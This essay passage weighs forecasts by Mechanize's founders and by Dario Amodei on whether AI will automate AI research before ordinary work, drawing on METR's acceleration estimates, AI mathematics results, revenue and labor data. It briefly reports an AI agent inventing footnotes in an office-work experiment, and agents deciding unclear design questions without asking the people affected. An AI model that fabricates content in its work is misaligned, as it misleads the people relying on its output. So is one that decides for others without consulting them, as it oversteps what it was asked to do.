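Another objection to the critics is that AI could greatly speed up AI research while it is still too expensive for most office work. Erdil expects AI workers at first to be no better than human brains at turning computing power into economic value, and not much faster than people at most tasks. But these averages may not apply to AI research. Developers can pay more to run a model faster, and they would do so first in the few jobs where speed and talent are worth most. AI research is an obvious candidate. This argument makes early automation of AI research more plausible, but it doesn't remove the need for experiments, since a researcher who thinks 50 times faster still has to wait for a model to finish training.

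AI might also increase the supply of chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that software is only one of three feedback loops. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes the other two as AI designing better chips, and AI and robots building more of them. Chip design is research, so speeding it up would support Amodei's picture even if the software loop stalled. But factories would still have to make the new chips, and Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrated on software because new hardware takes a long time to produce at scale. Erdil and Barnett agree that AI could speed up chip production, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably well beyond, which would already be a form of broad automation.

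### Evidence from inside Anthropic

When Patel mentioned in 2025 that a leading researcher was saving a day or more each week with AI, Erdil doubted that AI had sped up research that much. Anthropic has since estimated that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate, reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work. Anthropic also tested Claude against human researchers at choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

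Doing more of the work doesn't necessarily make progress faster. The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

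METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

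Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a similar index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same point, so the new acceleration is in addition to the one in 2024. But the 2024 acceleration shows that a new training method can speed up progress as much as METR now attributes mostly to AI.

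Estimates also differ on how much faster research labor must become to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that its employees would need an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean making research labor about 40 times faster, and guesses that 5 times would be enough. If half of AI progress comes from software, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve three times as fast. Under the formula with equal weights, that takes about 26 times the research effort at an elasticity of 0.7 and 9 times at an elasticity of 1. Anthropic's estimate, read as 40 times, implies a tighter bottleneck than the critics' 0.7, while Redwood's guess of 5 times implies a looser one than an elasticity of 1.

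METR's finding favors the looser end, unless AI's help to researchers has grown enormously since Anthropic made its estimate. How much AI helps is uncertain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merged each day that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled, but colleagues at METR disagreed. Anthropic's chip supply also grew throughout, so its researchers never had to work with a fixed stock of chips, as they would in a software-only singularity.

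## Which work AI has taken over first

Even without a runaway loop, AI could automate research before ordinary jobs if research were easier for machines. Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025 that research is harder to automate, because it requires so many different skills that AI would master many routine jobs first. Events since then have partly contradicted them.

### The tasks in a scientist's job

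In the Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists and assessed whether AI could do each one by abstract reasoning alone, by which they meant working only with language, logic or mathematics, including coding. They judged that AI could do six this way: standardizing drug dosages, teaching, writing papers, writing grant applications, advising doctors, and conferring with officials on health standards. Of these, only standardizing drug dosages ranked among the five most important tasks in the survey. The most important task was handling toxic materials safely. Weighting the tasks by the survey's importance scores lowers the share AI could do by abstract reasoning only slightly, from 43% to 40%.

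They then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they need only abstract reasoning, need complex computer use, or need a person on site. They concluded that much of research is physical work and managing long projects.

The labels are good evidence that a model that can only reason couldn't replace a laboratory scientist. They are weaker evidence against Amodei, whose geniuses can use any software and operate laboratory equipment remotely. Erdil and Barnett also labeled only research jobs. To show that AI will take over research later than ordinary work, they would have needed to label the tasks of nurses, shop assistants and accountants too, and many of those jobs would probably have scored worse. In his April 2025 essay, Erdil cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home earn 46% of US wages, so more than half of wages go to jobs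 that need someone on site.

Medical science is also an unusually physical kind of research. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and an AI researcher needs mostly a computer.

### Moravec's paradox

The founders use Moravec's paradox to explain why people overrate AI's progress toward doing science. The paradox is that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse. Besiroglu told Patel that evolution had little time to adapt the brain to recent activities such as chess and advanced mathematics, so machines overtake people at them quickly. Evolution has been refining older skills, such as movement, for much longer. Erdil estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as compiling a research report. He also mentioned an experiment in which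 Anthropic's model Claude got stuck for 48 hours in Mount Moon, a cave in a Pokémon game, though it could probably have told a player how to get out.

The same thing happens in office work. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member tried to hand over three parts of the job to AI agents. Claude wrote an article that was readable but full of small errors. The agents did much worse at publishing a finished article, which involves about two hours of tedious copying. One struggled to copy the text out of a Google document, and another invented the footnotes.

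But Moravec's paradox also suggests that AI will do the abstract parts of science before it does a clerk's chores, which is closer to Amodei's order of events than to the founders'. Erdil and Barnett avoid this conclusion by considering whole jobs. A researcher's job includes chores too, so they expected AI to take over "a large share of the general workforce" before it could fully take over research. Their argument leaves out the case where AI does the hard thinking and people do the rest, which could speed up science without automating any scientist's whole job.

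Salaries in AI research are high enough to justify expensive AI workers, and the work has other features that a list of tasks misses. Its value comes mostly from a few brilliant ideas, and a bad idea does little harm if an experiment exposes it, whereas a surgeon has to be right nearly every time. Few laws require a person to do the work. AI companies also know this job better than any other and have years of their own records to train on. These are reasons for companies to use AI in research as soon as it is good enough, but they don't show that it will be good enough soon.

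Which work AI takes over first may depend more on how easy the results are to check than on whether the work is routine. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI often completes very large software engineering projects when the results are easy to check. Largely for that reason, its author raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Amodei made a similar distinction in his early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He was very confident about tasks with checkable results, such as coding, and a little less confident about planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like CRISPR. If ease of checking does matter more, AI will take over some research before some routine work.

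### What the founders said in April 2025

Several of the founders' statements from that month are specific enough to compare with later events:

- Erdil expected AI to be able to do "literally everything" that people do remotely by around 2045, with about a 30% chance of this within ten years. Besiroglu's date was about five years, or 20%, sooner.
- Erdil had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that would interest a mathematician even slightly, or an interesting connection between two fields.
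- Besiroglu said he would change his mind considerably if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion. He gave $100 billion about a 40% chance and said it would not move him much.
- Erdil expected the growth of AI revenue to slow, and said he would be surprised if it at least doubled every year for eight years.

Erdil reached his date in two ways. First, he estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work that can be done remotely, and considered when the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. At a constant growth rate, it would take seven or eight years, but he thought growth would slow. Second, he assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaced. In late 2024, all of Nvidia's datacenter chips together had roughly one two-thousandth of the computing power of all human brains. He calculated that with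 $10 trillion a year of spending and steadily cheaper chips, AI's computing power would be well above that of human brains in 20 years.

Besiroglu instead counted the major abilities AI had gained, such as playing complex games or using language. By his count, a new one had arrived about every three years, with training compute growing about a thousandfold between them. He thought several abilities were still missing, and that the world could afford only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in compute. His method depends heavily on what counts as one ability, and Patel objected that reasoning had needed little extra compute once language models existed.

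### Mathematics fell early

Erdil's remark about mathematics described only the models of the time, but the founders used it as evidence that AI lacked the creativity research needs. It was out of date within about a year. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, the kind of connection Erdil had found missing. The model used existing tools. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said it "did not invent something fundamentally new".

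The 372 results that OpenAI released in October were more original. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers can't efficiently improve on the standard approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for years. She told him that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code", built by a recursive method she called crazy, and that the paper was impossible to read without AI help.

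In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers whose original form dates from 1859. The proof comes with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this as a central algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP problem.

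The timing fits the founders' scheme fairly well, since mathematics needs no laboratory, a computer can check a proof, and Erdil and Barnett listed proving theorems among the things abstract reasoning could do. But the originality does not fit, because Erdil had explained the models' success by their vast knowledge, such as remembering an obscure theorem from 1850, and this construction was new. Besiroglu had also given new conceptual schemes in mathematics as an example of what AI research requires. The founders' argument that AI research is hard to automate has therefore lost one of its main supports.

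People still chose the questions, though. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, which means the model solved or advanced roughly 9% of them. In August, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quoted OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company's model Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. The October results make AI look more inventive than that, but people posed those questions too.

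### Revenue has grown faster than Erdil expected

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% to 47%, so Erdil was right that it would slow at some point, but even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. Besiroglu's thresholds were for OpenAI, and Anthropic's current rate of $68 billion a year is below both.

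Erdil thought Nvidia's revenue was the best measure to extrapolate. In April 2025, he said its annualized revenue was rising steadily by about $20 billion each quarter. Over the year to October 2026, it rose by an average of $59 billion each quarter. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the latest quarter, 103% more than a year before. The company expects growth of about 75% in its next fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

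Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion is now about 43 times Nvidia's annualized revenue, or 5.4 doublings away. At the past year's pace, Nvidia would reach it in early 2032. If the growth rate instead falls by about 30% with each doubling from today, which was Erdil's central assumption, Nvidia would reach it in early 2043. The boom is still compatible with a date near 2045, but only if growth starts slowing soon. Nvidia's revenue is also an imperfect measure, because companies buy chips for work they hope AI will do later.

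The revenue supports the founders' advice to AI companies to put office work ahead of assisting scientists. Amodei described banks, drug companies and other large firms buying Anthropic's coding tool unusually fast. However, coding is a small part of ordinary work. Epoch AI counts about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States with median pay of $133,000, or a little over 1% of all US wages. The ease of checking code explains why coding came first better than Erdil and Barnett's suggestion to automate "whatever is being paid the most money". Coding is also a large part of AI research, so its automation is evidence for both sides.

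### Mass automation has not come first

The Remote Labor Index tests remote work more directly, by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) still put AI's failure rate above 95%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

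That is a very fast rise, given that Erdil didn't expect AI to be able to do everything people do remotely until 2045. But a freelance project leaves out much of an ordinary job, such as working with the same colleagues for months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. The index also measures whether AI can do a project, while Erdil's argument about computing power was about whether there would be enough chips to do everyone's work.

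The wider economy shows much less change. US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026). That growth rate is near the low end of the range for the past two years and only slightly above the 1.9% average for 1988 to 2022.

Employment figures are harder to interpret. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired, and name AI as a possible cause. But the decline began two years before Erdil told Patel that AI agents couldn't even book a flight properly, so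 AI probably explains little of the early decline.

Robots are still at the trial stage. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Nobody has yet automated physical work on a large scale with such machines, as one would expect from Moravec's paradox.

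Strictly speaking, the founders' prediction has not failed, since AI has neither fully taken over research nor set off explosive progress in the economy, medicine or technology. But the order so far is closer to the one they argued against. Anthropic estimates that AI already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, and nothing comparable is visible across ordinary jobs.

### Amodei on slow adoption

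Amodei told Patel that the economy lags because there are two fast exponentials, one in what models can do and a later one in how widely businesses use them. Even an easy-to-install coding tool takes time to spread through a large company, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it, executives have to justify the cost, and someone has to plan the rollout for perhaps 3,000 developers. He expected adoption to be faster than for any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

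He said the country of geniuses clearly didn't exist yet, but he gave a 90% chance that it would within ten years and had a hunch that it would take only one to three. Once it existed, he thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow within one or two years, or at most five. He limits how much computing power Anthropic buys because he is cautious about this delay, and overestimating growth by a single year could bankrupt the company.

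Patel objected that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that AI can't do the job. He argued that companies hire people all the time even though hiring is slow and risky, whereas an AI could read all of a company's messages in minutes. His argument is a good one for whole jobs, and the errors in Epoch AI's office experiment support it. Amodei's point about slow adoption is stronger for coding, where large firms adopt the same tools months later than start-ups. AI companies adopt AI quickly and do work that suits it, so slow adoption elsewhere makes it more likely that research will change before ordinary work does.

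Amodei also conceded part of the founders' argument about medicine. After an AI finds a cure, he said, someone still has to manufacture it, get it through regulators and deliver it to patients. He pointed out that the world hasn't eradicated polio after 50 years with a vaccine.

### Mechanize turns to software engineering

Mechanize set out to automate all work but soon concentrated on software engineering. Six weeks after the company's launch, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted in *How to fully automate software engineering* that AI would soon write most code without eliminating most engineers' jobs. They noted that compilers already produce nearly all machine code, yet the number of engineers has kept growing. They expected engineers to spend more time on planning, testing and coordination. They therefore thought software engineering might be "one of the first, yet also one of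 the last" white-collar jobs that AI automates.

The founders were right that AI would take over writing code. Mechanize now tells job applicants that they won't write much code themselves, because "humans writing code is too slow". The founders' prediction that software engineering as a whole would be automated late is hard to test. They count it as fully automated only when AI can do nearly everything a person can do at a computer, so it would come late almost by definition.

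Mechanize, which has about 35 staff, automatically grades AI's work on its simulated projects, and AI laboratories use the grades as rewards in training. One engineer typically takes about a week to make a project and spends most of that time making the grading fair and reliable. New staff tend to underestimate what AI agents can do, so the company advises them to make their first idea ten times harder. It looks for projects that expose real weaknesses, such as settling an unclear design question without asking the people affected, or ignoring a project's existing conventions. These are failures of cooperation and care more than of reasoning, which fits what the founders said AI lacked.

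Selling to the best-funded customers makes business sense, but it is in tension with the founders' thesis. They chose the ordinary occupation that overlaps most with AI research. If their product works, it will help automate AI research, which they consider less important, before most other jobs.

Neither Erdil nor Besiroglu seems to have published a revised date for full automation. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks their forecasts and others', found that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that its developer would rather keep than all of its human software engineers.
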